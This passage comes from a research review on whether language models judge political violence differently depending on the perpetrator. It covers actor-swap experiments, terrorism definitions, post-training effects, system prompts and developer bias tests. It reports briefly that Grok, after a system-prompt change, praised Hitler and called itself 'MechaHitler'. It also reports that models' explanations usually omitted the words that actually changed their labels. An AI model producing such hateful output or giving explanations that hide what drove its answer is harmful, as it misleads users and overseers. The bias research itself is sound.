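The errors of both specialized models together put limits on the gap in the coders' own labels, $G_{\text{coders}}$. With 500 reports in each half, the overall gap $G_{\text{model}}$ of a model that makes $e$ errors can differ from it by no more than

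$$|G_{\text{coders}}-G_{\text{model}}|\le\frac{e}{500}$$

In the Nigerian reports, the coders applied the label between 25.7 and 36.3 points less often to state actors than to non-state actors. This range is where two others overlap, since AfroConfliBERT's 28 errors imply a gap of 25.1 to 36.3 points and AfroConfliLLAMA's 30 errors imply a gap of 25.7 to 37.7. Of the 273 Nigerian reports the coders gave the label, roughly 46 to 72 were therefore about state actors and 201 to 227 about non-state actors.

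Mistral's and OLMo's gaps fall inside that range, and Llama's is a tenth of a point outside it. Only Gemma's gap is clearly below it. Gemma was the least accurate of the six models, even though its small gap makes it look the fairest. It classified 46 of the 409 Nigerian battles as violence against civilians, and if many of those battles involved soldiers or police, the errors would have narrowed its gap. For Cameroon, the same calculation gives a coders' gap of between 4.4 and 17.2 points, and every model's gap except Gemma's is inside that range. The overall gaps are therefore no evidence that any of these models favours the state.

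The calculation treats the coders' labels as correct. If journalists or coders describe killings by soldiers too gently, a model trained on their work will do the same and still score as accurate, because comparing it with the same labels cannot reveal the problem.

The coding rules also put some state violence in categories other than attacks on civilians. ACLED's codebook puts a report of police fatally shooting peaceful protesters under protests, and an air strike on a village under explosions. Violence by law enforcement counts as an attack on civilians when it amounts to severe government overreach. Armies have aircraft and police forces manage demonstrations, so these rules probably remove more state violence than rebel violence from that category. The real gap of about 30 points in Nigeria therefore reflects how often each side's violence received one label, not how much each side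 harmed civilians. The database has a separate column that marks all events in which civilians were the main target, which would have suited the comparison better.

### Errors on each side

The recognition and false-alarm gaps are stronger evidence, because they compare reports that the coders had classified the same way. Of the 24 gaps in the table, 11 are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Nine of the 11 favour the state. In Nigeria, Mistral recognized violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when the perpetrators were state actors. There were only 46 to 72 such reports, so the difference amounts to 10 to 16 of them, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

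However, a fixed bias towards governments does not fit all the results. OLMo recognized state violence less often than non-state violence in Nigeria but more often in Cameroon. The kinds of events may also differ, since violence against civilians includes both a policeman attacking a journalist during a curfew and separatists kidnapping someone. A small model may find the kidnapping easier to classify, whoever commits it.

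The models' labels for some individual reports do look like a double standard. When militants looted two houses in the Cameroonian town of Waza, all four general models called it violence against civilians, although the coders had filed it under strategic developments. When soldiers looted the village of Bengang and fired into the air, only Gemma called it violence against civilians, and the other three called it a riot. The events are similar but not the same, and both come from a list of the 20 on which the models disagreed most. Swapping "militants" and "soldiers" in each report could settle whether the models apply a double standard.

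When a model disagrees with human coders, the model is not always wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, agreement rose among people and between people and models.

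In one of the Nigerian reports, gunmen in Oron killed a police orderly and abducted a judge. The coders called it a battle, while five of the six models, including both specialized ones, called it violence against civilians. Under the codebook, an attack on a policeman who is unarmed and cannot fight back is violence against a civilian, so the correct label depends on whether the orderly was armed. If such doubtful cases are more common on one side, even an impartial model will have different error rates for the two sides.

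Muki and Owolabi also count a narrower set of errors, those in which a model confuses battles with attacks on civilians. They treat battles as legitimate violence and attacks on civilians as illegitimate. Gemma classified 62 of the 339 Cameroonian battles (18%) as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. This shows a tendency to overidentify violence against civilians, but it cannot show whether Gemma applies a double standard, because the count combines state and non-state actors. If a battle between soldiers and separatists is mislabeled, the label could imply that either side attacked civilians. The "battle" category also does not mean that the violence was lawful. ACLED uses it even when civilians die in the crossfire, and according to its codebook, the term "state forces" does not imply legitimacy.

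Worked examples in the prompt had inconsistent effects on these errors. For Llama, the excess of wrongly condemned battles fell from 10.3 points without examples to zero with five per category. For OLMo, it rose from 2.5 points to 10.4. The published examples may have contributed, since all five that illustrate violence against civilians have soldiers, police or security forces as perpetrators. A model could learn from them to associate state forces with that category. Swap experiments that use examples should balance the perpetrators within each category.

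### Replacing the actor

The actor substitutions in Muki and Owolabi's study come closest to a swap experiment. In Cameroon their flip rates ranged from 0% for AfroConfliBERT to 13.3% for Mistral, and in Nigeria from 0% for three of the models to 20% for Llama. None of the 12 rates differed significantly from the same model's control flip rate. Adding up all six models gives the following totals:

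| Country | Labels changed after actor substitutions | Labels changed after neutral edits |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 24 of 270 (8.9%) | 11 of 90 (12.2%) |
| Nigeria | 13 of 180 (7.2%) | 5 of 114 (4.4%) |

The test could have detected only very large effects. For Nigeria, each model was tested on 30 substitutions and 19 neutral edits. Even if no neutral edit had changed a label, at least 7 of the 30 substitutions (23%) would have had to change one for the result to be significant. The researchers also used only reports that they had scored as clear-cut, which excludes the less clear reports, where a model could most easily favour one side.

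More fundamentally, many of the substitutions may not have replaced one side with the other. The example in the paper's method section replaces "Police" with "Unidentified Armed Group". But the worked example in its appendix replaces "military" with "security forces", and the replacement terms it lists for Nigeria are "security forces", "security personnel", "military personnel", "authorities", "armed forces" and "government troops". Those six terms account for 90 of the 180 Nigerian substitutions and 9 of the 13 changed labels. If the original words also referred to the state, as in the worked example, at least half of the Nigerian test compared one name for government forces with another. In that case, the low flip rates show that the models' labels rarely change when a synonym is substituted, and they are no evidence that the models treat soldiers and rebels alike.

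### Condemning words

The models reacted more strongly to words that pass judgment on an act. In Cameroon, inserting "violating human rights" changed the models' judgments in four of six cases, a flip rate of 66.7% with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 96%. The six cases are probably a single report that each of the six models read once, because the number of cases for every phrase in the paper is a multiple of six. The 50% flip rate for the verb "engaged" is also based on six cases.

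The evidence from Nigeria is better. "Unprovoked", whose effect the first section described, and "using excessive force" each appear in 114 cases. "Using excessive force" changed 19.3% of labels, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. In Cameroon the two phrases changed 16.7% and 14.9% of labels, not significantly different from the 12.2% for neutral edits there. Condemning phrases significantly changed the labels of only two models, OLMo (34.2%) and Mistral (26.3%), and only in Nigeria. Excuses such as "in self-defense" had no significant effect on any model in either country.

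Some of these changes may be reasonable. "Unprovoked", for example, suggests that the victims were not fighting, so the event is more likely to have been an attack on civilians. The finding still matters for comparing states with armed groups, because governments and news agencies choose how to describe each side. Suppose that reports about rebels contain a condemning phrase 30 percentage points more often than reports about soldiers, and that such a phrase moves an extra 17% of labels to "violence against civilians". The model would then pass on the sources' bias as a gap of about five points between the two sides, even if it ignored who had acted.

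When a label changed, the models' explanations usually omitted the inserted words. Llama gave a new reason in 98% of these cases but mentioned the words in only 18%. For Mistral, the figures were 81% and 8%.

### When a definition decides the answer

For some acts, coding rules require different labels for state forces and rebels. ACLED's codebook classifies arrests by non-state groups as abductions, which count as violence against civilians, but it does not count arrests by state forces within the normal judicial process. A model that follows the codebook should change its label when "police" is replaced with "rebels" in a report of such an arrest.

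A group can also become "state forces" while its members stay the same. The codebook's example is the Taliban, who were a rebel group until they took power in Afghanistan and have counted as state forces since. If the same fighters detained the same kind of suspect before and after that date, the correct label could differ. However, coders can also record an "arrest" by another group that controls territory, if it detains somebody important or large numbers of people. A researcher who wants to measure a double standard should leave out detentions, or state in both versions that no court was involved, because detention outside the law counts as an abduction for state forces as well.

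The word "terrorism" causes the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Global Terrorism Database reserves it for attacks by non-state actors. A model that follows this definition could always call a rebel's bombing of a market terrorism and never call an army's bombing of the same market terrorism, while rating both attacks equally severe.

Models respond to the definition they receive. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three models news articles about assassinations and asked whether each article described terrorism under each of four published definitions, including the Global Terrorism Database's. The models answered yes, no or undetermined. The researchers measured the share of articles on which two definitions led to different answers. As a control, they paraphrased one definition without changing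 its rules.

| Model | Answers that differed between definitions | Answers that differed between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 22.1% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.8% | 13.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 found terrorism in 29% of the articles under one definition and 52.5% under another. In one article, gunmen had shot dead an army general outside his home. All three models called this terrorism under a definition that does not distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not under one that says the main victims are generally civilians. The answer depended on the victim's status, which would matter more often for rebels, who attack soldiers, than for governments, whose domestic opponents include fewer soldiers.

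Mamaev and colleagues did not isolate the effect of excluding states, because their definitions differ in several ways at once. They also deliberately included borderline articles, which probably raised the figures, and they could not determine which answers were correct. Their results do show that a study reporting how often a model applies the label "terrorism" must also report the definition.

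A swap experiment could distinguish a double standard from the effect of how a model defines terrorism by asking about each matched pair twice, once with no definition and once with a definition that explicitly covers governments. Suppose a model calls 80% of rebel bombings and 20% of identical army bombings terrorism without a definition, but 78% and 70% with the inclusive one. The gap falls from 60 points to 8, so the model's usual meaning of the word accounts for 52 points. The remaining 8 points are harder to excuse, although the test would need to be repeated with a paraphrased definition to check that they are stable.

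### One country in place of another

The models in the West African study are too small to be good evidence about the large models of late 2026. The closest published swap experiment on larger recent models appears to be *Poli-Bias*, in which both sides are countries. It tested seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 397B, on 5,600 matched pairs. In one scenario, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. The second version swaps the attacker and target and changes nothing else. Half of the 32 country pairs are enemies or rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half are controls, made up of either countries at peace with each other, such as France and Germany, or invented countries.

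Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 15, based on wording, severity, arguments, legal standards and the assignment of blame. Every model was less consistent about rivals than about the control countries, by 0.5 points (Gemma) to 2.1 points (Qwen3.5 122B). Like the absolute gap, the score ignores direction, so it is positive even for an impartial model. When the researchers reworded only the opening line of the prompt, the average score was still 2.5. Swapping rival countries raised it to 3.8.

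The models' own severity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed by an average of 0.37 points when rivals swapped places and 0.22 points when control countries did. Most ratings were close to 10, which left little room for a difference. A researcher comparing soldiers with rebels should therefore include acts less extreme than bombing an apartment building.

*Poli-Bias* also reports that, among pairs of answers that favoured one side, 192 of 215 favoured South Korea over North Korea, 176 of 204 favoured Ukraine over Russia, and 171 of 193 favoured Israel over Iran. These counts depend partly on the judge, since the preference for Israel and South Korea shrank in a smaller sample when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge. Even so, bias for or against particular countries could distort any test that compares states with armed groups. If a model is biased against a particular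 government, it may judge that government's soldiers more harshly than rebels, and a study of a single war could not distinguish this from a general preference for rebels. Testing several governments, plus an invented country with an invented rebel movement, would make the comparison more general.

Part of the inconsistency arose because the models judged one version of a scenario implausible. In 22.3% of the rival pairs, Qwen3.5 122B disputed the facts or a country's status for only one of the two countries. Its score for rivals fell from 5.0 to 3.3 when the researchers excluded all pairs in which it had raised such an objection. Instructing it to accept the stated facts lowered the score by about one point. The problem would be worse with armed groups, since few rebel movements have aircraft that can drop a 2,000-pound bomb. Matched pairs should therefore use acts that both sides commit,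 such as burning a village, shelling a town or shooting prisoners.

The same study used only English, but the language of a question may also affect a model's judgments. Muki and Owolabi cite a 2025 article by Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel in the *Journal of Peace Research* on how the language of a user's question affects ChatGPT's estimates of deaths in conflicts. Such an effect could be mistaken for a double standard about perpetrators. If a government's supporters and its opponents ask about the same air strike in different languages and get different death tolls, they will also get different impressions of how grave it was, even though the attack and the attacker are the same. Stating the number of deaths in every description removes the difference in death tolls, and running each matched pair in the languages of both sides would show whether any gap in the verdicts remains.

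## How post-training and system prompts change the verdicts

One earlier experiment did compare left-wing with right-wing attackers, on models older than those of late 2026. *The misclassification of terrorism in large language models*, a 2025 working paper by Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas, found that models classified hypothetical incidents as terrorism more readily when the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than when the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing (cited in Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*). The result shows the direction of the gap, but only for a single label whose use depends heavily on the definition.

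A researcher could find where such a gap arises by running the same matched pairs on the pre-trained model, on each later version, and on the finished model with and without its system prompt. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for violent acts, but researchers have compared training stages on other political questions, and developers have tested how evenly their models treat opposing views.

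### How ratings change a gap

A researcher can get a verdict from a pre-trained model by ending each description with "Was this terrorism? Answer:" and recording the probability that the model continues with "yes" rather than "no". This probability is $q_R$ for a right-wing attacker and $q_L$ for a left-wing one.

Much of post-training relies on ratings. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r$. They then adjust the chat model so that it earns high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, notes that direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that skips the reward model, pursues the same objective. At the optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

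$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;q(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $\Delta_R$ be the reward for "yes" minus the reward for "no" when the attacker is right-wing, and $\Delta_L$ the same difference when the attacker is left-wing. The log-odds of "yes" for the right-wing attacker are then

$$\ln\frac{p_R}{1-p_R}=\ln\frac{q_R}{1-q_R}+\frac{\Delta_R}{\beta}$$

The left-wing attacker has the same equation with $L$ in place of $R$. Subtracting one from the other gives

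$$\text{gap after training}=\text{gap before training}+\frac{\Delta_R-\Delta_L}{\beta}$$

with both gaps in log-odds. If the ratings are perfectly even-handed, $\Delta_R$ equals $\Delta_L$ and the gap from pre-training survives intact. Ratings can remove it only by favouring the other side.

Percentages can hide a gap that remains after post-training. Suppose a pre-trained model answers "yes" 70% of the time for right-wing attackers and 60% for left-wing ones, and ratings add 3 to the log-odds for both. The figures become 97.9% and 96.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1, but the difference in log-odds is still 0.44. For a less clear-cut act, on which the trained model is close to 50%, the same difference produces a gap of about 11 points. Researchers comparing training stages should therefore use log-odds and include borderline acts. Real training only approximates the formula,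 because it usually stops short of the optimum and changes internal numbers that all prompts share.

The researcher can also test the reward model itself by attaching the same written verdict to both halves of a matched pair and comparing the scores. No one appears to have run this test on attackers, but reward models can be politically biased. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues reported that training reward models for truthfulness gave them a left-leaning bias, which Phan and colleagues take as a reason to correct models afterwards. Political bias can therefore come from ratings meant to reward something else. Fulay and colleagues' finding concerns political opinions, so it gives no estimate of $\Delta_R-\Delta_L$ for an attack.

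### Example answers and new text

Developers usually train the model to imitate example answers before they use ratings. If those examples call right-wing attacks terrorism and left-wing attacks clashes, the gap in its verdicts should change as soon as it learns from them.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), by Ceron and colleagues, measured how much political material is in several open training datasets. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the left-leaning share of the political documents.

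| Data | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (pre-training) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 72% |
| RefinedWeb (pre-training) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 69% |
| Dolma 3 (pre-training) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 (pre-training) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 62% |
| SFT3 (example answers) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 86% |
| DPO3 (preferences) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 82% |

The post-training data contain less political material, but that material leans further left. If a model learned the average judgment of partisan authors, as in the formula $(2p-1)d$ for human writers, its gap would be 0.28 of the authors' own double standard after training on Dolma 3 and 0.73 after training on the example answers alone. This assumes that left-leaning documents judge right-wing violence more harshly, but a document can lean left just because it recommends a carbon tax. For preference data,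 the effect also depends on which of two answers the raters chose, which a count of documents doesn't capture.

Post-training seems to shift models' opinions to the left. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites work by Faulborn and colleagues in which pre-trained models often took fairly neutral political positions, while versions trained to follow instructions held more left-leaning economic and cultural views. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues in which 18 models leaned towards Biden over Trump, and more strongly after post-training. These results are compatible with Lerner and Yvon's finding that instruction training barely changes which parties' texts a model predicts well. A model may predict a manifesto about as well as before and still give a different answer when asked for its opinion.

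Further training can also move a model to the right. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested how readily four open models accept a user's arguments in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. A simulated user with a left-wing or right-wing profile argued over five turns, and a panel of models judged whether the tested model accepted the argument. In the strictest version, left-wing and right-wing users each defended both the progressive and the conservative side of the same 62 propositions. After statistical adjustment, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one.

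They then trained two of the models further on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Both collections came from a shared set of 52,304 articles. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each version was to accept a left-wing user's argument.

| Model | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 | +0.1 |

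Only the choice of text varied in the experiment, so it caused the difference. The original Qwen3-8B already favoured left-wing users, as the Wikipedia version did, so most of the change came from Grokipedia. A modest amount of text was enough to erase a lean that appeared in all four models.

Left-wing and right-wing users in the experiment supported the same position with different reasons, so it is not a swap. One might oppose a tax increase as a burden on workers and the other as state overreach, and a model may find one kind of reason more convincing. Elbouanani and colleagues also measured agreement with users, not verdicts on attackers. Still, their method would transfer easily to such verdicts. A researcher could run matched pairs on the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions and see whether the signed gap changes with their political lean.

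### Neutral answers and what lies behind them

Post-training may change a model's answers more than its internal associations. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after post-training. Earlier work used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican text from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored each one along that direction. The scores spanned 1.75 before post-training and 0.40 after.

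The generated text also changed after post-training. The pre-trained model continued the abortion sentence with "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The post-trained model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and began listing the arguments on each side.

Tam then pushed the internal activity of both versions towards particular partisan features. When pushed towards anti-Biden rhetoric, the pre-trained model called government diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model kept describing them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training left the model's partisan knowledge in place but cut its connection to the output.

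"Cut" is probably too strong, because in the earlier work, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did make it write partisan text, so a connection remains. Tam also points out that each push moved the partisan score equally in both versions, but this follows from how the score is calculated and isn't evidence of what the models represent. Because the direction comes from the post-trained model, scores from the pre-trained one may not measure partisanship at all. The study covers only one small model from 2024 and did not examine verdicts on attackers.

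Tam argues that models look left-leaning on questionnaires partly because they have to agree or disagree, whereas an open question lets them present both sides. A severity score is also a forced answer, so a post-trained model could describe a left-wing and a right-wing arson in equally careful prose and still score them differently. A swap experiment should therefore ask for both a description and a score.

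### Naming a group and hinting at it

Companies also train models not to stereotype groups. The InstructGPT results suggested that this can make a model careful with the word for a group without removing the underlying association. In the formula for ratings, training then adds a correction for prompts that contain the word "Muslim" but little or none for prompts that contain only a name such as Ayman Elamin.

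Research on other kinds of bias shows a similar pattern. According to *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, models trained to follow instructions often show less explicit bias, while implicit bias may persist. Further preference training reduced only explicit bias. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models showed little overt racial prejudice when a text mentioned race, but substantial bias when the text signalled race only through African American English, particularly in models trained with human feedback.

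Post-training can also overcorrect. The same review cites Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained to follow instructions favoured female and Black job applicants but put applicants with disabilities at a disadvantage. Both effects were much weaker in pre-trained models. A swap experiment could therefore show that post-training reversed the gap for one group, left it unchanged for another and created one for a third.

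Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity and, separately, to criticize Islam. It wrote a long attack on Christianity with about ten headings, from institutional abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws, governments and extremist movements. This is a single pair of answers, and the request involved no violent act. Huff and Lucas, however, found that models called an incident terrorism more readily when the perpetrator was Muslim. Models may be more protective of Muslims when a user asks for criticism and harsher on them when a user asks for a label. If so, testing only one of these tasks would give the wrong direction for the other.

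A researcher can separate the effects by writing each matched pair twice, once with an explicit label and once with an indirect cue. For religion, the cue could be a name or a place of worship. Names reveal little about politics, so the political cue could be a presidential campaign sticker on the attacker's car. A gap that appears only with the indirect cue would suggest that training suppressed the response to the label without removing the association.

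### Written principles and consistency training

Some developers also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits. One trait is aiming to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and another is avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour under its constitution, the company's main statement of how the model should behave.

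All of these principles concern viewpoints. If a model generalizes from them to people, the signed gap between its scores for left-wing and right-wing attackers should shrink. If it learns only to avoid sounding partisan, the wording of its verdicts will change, but the scores may not. Anthropic has not published a comparison that could distinguish these outcomes.

Phan and colleagues trained for consistency more directly. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open Chinese model, on about 1,000 prompts, with one reward for framing an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and another for doing what the user asked. They needed both rewards because a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge, and one rewarded only for helpfulness learns to adopt whatever slant the user requests.

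Training raised the model's score for consistent tone from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%, on 50 pairs of opposing topics such as socialism and capitalism. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the large commercial models on average, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The comparison favours the trained model, because its reward used the same list of biased techniques as the test. The helpfulness score averages the ratings of individual answers, so despite its name, "Helpfulness Consistency", it can be the same for a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other as for a model that half-helps both.

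The training also improved results on other tests. On Anthropic's public set of paired requests, Qwen3-14B improved from 82% to 98%. Another test measured the relative weight the model gives to the lives of different groups by making it choose between outcomes that affect them. After training, the weights were closer to equal across races, religions and political orientations. This result is the most relevant to political violence, because a model that gives victims' lives unequal weight may also judge attacks on them unequally.

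One extension is to reward models for giving equal severity scores to matched pairs of attacks. This would target the double standard directly, but it would have to exclude pairs in which identity changes the act, such as an arrest by police and a detention by rebels. Learning to ignore that difference would make a model less accurate without making it fairer.

### Grok and its system prompt

A system prompt is much easier to change than a trained model. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, said that a new prompt can alter behaviour quickly without a full update (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X.

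In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of how Grok's answers had changed. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). The analysis examined thousands of answers (WBUR, 2025). One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016.

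| Date in 2025 | Where the answer came from | Which side was more violent? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The Times, using that day's system prompt | No answer "without neutral statistics" |
| 17 June | A public reply on X | The right |
| 6 July | The Times, using the new system prompt | The left |

The June reply came after one user posted about "the violent Democrat Party" and another asked Grok the question under that post. Grok wrote that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him*. It named the Capitol riot and the 2019 shooting in El Paso, and added that left-wing violence was rising. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and wrote that he was working on it. When a user asked whether it agreed with Musk, Grok replied that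 it did not fully agree, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. When the Times questioned Grok with this prompt, it answered that data and analysis associated the left with more violent incidents. Within days, the public version praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the instruction. On 11 July, xAI introduced a prompt that told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. Four days later, it restored an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

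The prompts moved answers in both directions. FlowingData quotes the Times's finding that by 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Times also tested a business version that runs without these editorial instructions, and it was much more neutral across all the questions, similar to ChatGPT or Gemini.

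The contrast between the May and July answers is good evidence that a few sentences in a system prompt can turn a refusal into a claim about one side. The June reply is weaker evidence about prompts because it came from the live service in response to a hostile post. The Times asked its questions without such a post, so the post could explain part of the difference.

None of this shows how xAI trained the model, because the same trained model could give all three answers under different prompts. The business version was neutral across 41 questions, but that doesn't show how it would answer this one, or whether its neutrality comes from pre-training or post-training.

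The case also cannot show whether Grok had a double standard about a fixed act. The question was about base rates, and a prompt that discredits the media can change which statistics a model trusts without changing how severely it judges an arson. To measure the effect on verdicts, a researcher would run the same matched pairs under the old and the new prompt. With $\bar v_R$ and $\bar v_L$ as the average severity scores for right-wing and left-wing attackers, the effect on the double standard is

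$$\Delta G=(\bar v_R-\bar v_L)_{\text{new}}-(\bar v_R-\bar v_L)_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose the model scores right-wing attackers 8.0 and left-wing attackers 7.6 under the old prompt, and 7.1 and 7.3 under the new one. The gap moves from +0.4 to −0.2, a shift of 0.6 points in favour of right-wing attackers. The model has also become more lenient with both groups, which $\Delta G$, the change in the gap, doesn't measure. The control would be a reworded version of the old prompt.

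Prompts that ask for neutrality also have side effects. Phan and colleagues tested Claude models with Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. The models' tone became more consistent, but their answers became less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores barely changed. In an extreme case, Jakob and colleagues' request for objectivity stopped Llama 4 Maverick from giving valid answers to most prompts. A neutrality prompt can therefore remove a measured gap by making the model avoid verdicts. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that more users trust models prompted towards neutrality, but users' trust in a model's tone doesn't show that it judges all sides by the same standard.

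### How developers test for even treatment

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not mention political violence or prescribe a test. A double standard that a model learned from its training text without its developer intending it would not obviously breach the neutrality rule.

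Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's November post on even-handedness in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true neutrality impossible and proposes eight techniques for approximating it.

A month before Anthropic's post, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test of about 500 questions, with five per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1 (most biased), GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged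 conservative ones did.

The five questions on a topic ask about different things, so an uneven result could come from the questions themselves. On immigration, for example, the neutral conservative question is about the costs of an open border, while the neutral liberal one asks why conservatives oppose immigrants. The OpenAI published example closest to political violence asks why the United States does not use the military to make its borders safer, and it names no attacker.

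The paired requests in Anthropic's test match each other more closely. For each pair, the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether one answer is better or both are similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* defines the score as the share of pairs judged similarly helpful. Like the absolute gap, this score does not show which side a model favours, so if a model scores 95%, its roughly 68 uneven pairs could all favour the same side.

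The setup also affects the ranking of models. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. Grok 4 scored 96% in that test, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues later used the public set of requests. The model versions differ, and the graders or prompts may too, so the drop does not show that Grok became less fair.

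Graders disagree about what counts as even treatment. Human graders agreed with each other on 85% of pairs of answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer looked neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

Later Claude models score about as high or higher. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 95% and 96% in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, separates the effect of the model from that of the system prompt. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 94.9% and Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement was on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. With no system prompt involved,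 the change must come from the models themselves, but the comparison does not show which stage of training caused it.

Neither company has published a test that keeps a violent act the same and changes only the attacker. The example topics Anthropic names for its even-handedness test are education policy, police reform and abortion. Its system card covers violent extremism in the chapter on harmful requests, which looks at whether the model helps or impersonates extremists. A model could refuse every extremist equally and still judge their attacks by different standards. Anthropic already runs its even-handedness test with and without the Claude.ai system prompt, so adding pairs of attacks that differ only in the attacker would show whether the prompt changes the verdicts as well as the tone.

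## When a difference in verdicts is political bias

Comparing a model's verdicts on attacks that differ only in the attacker can show that a label changes the verdict, but not that the change is unjustified. On a strict view, any such change is unjustified because the same act deserves the same verdict whoever commits it.

### The strict view

People usually blame someone for what that person did, intended and could have foreseen, and party membership is none of these. The strict view also guards against excuses by allowing no exceptions, since almost any partisan can find a reason why the other side's arson is worse than it looks.

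The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that whoever condemns one act must condemn every other act with the same general features. This is weaker than the strict view because "committed by a police officer" is also a general feature, and Hare's principle doesn't specify which features count. A defender of the strict view has to add that the perpetrator's identity never counts.

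There are two good reasons to doubt that a difference in verdicts is always political bias when only the identity label changes. First, a short description omits most of what matters, so a careful reader will use the label as evidence about what was left out. Second, what an act is sometimes depends on who does it. A bailiff who takes a debtor's furniture under a court order is enforcing a judgment, while a neighbour who takes the same furniture is stealing it.

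The strict view is compatible with the point about evidence if it applies only when the text fully describes an act, including its motive, target, legality and harm. A label may then influence the verdict only when the description is incomplete. The bailiff is a harder case, because a complete description has to include the bailiff's authority. Comparisons between left and right or between religions mostly raise the problem of evidence, while comparisons between states and armed groups also raise the problem of authority.

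### What the labels "left" and "right" predict

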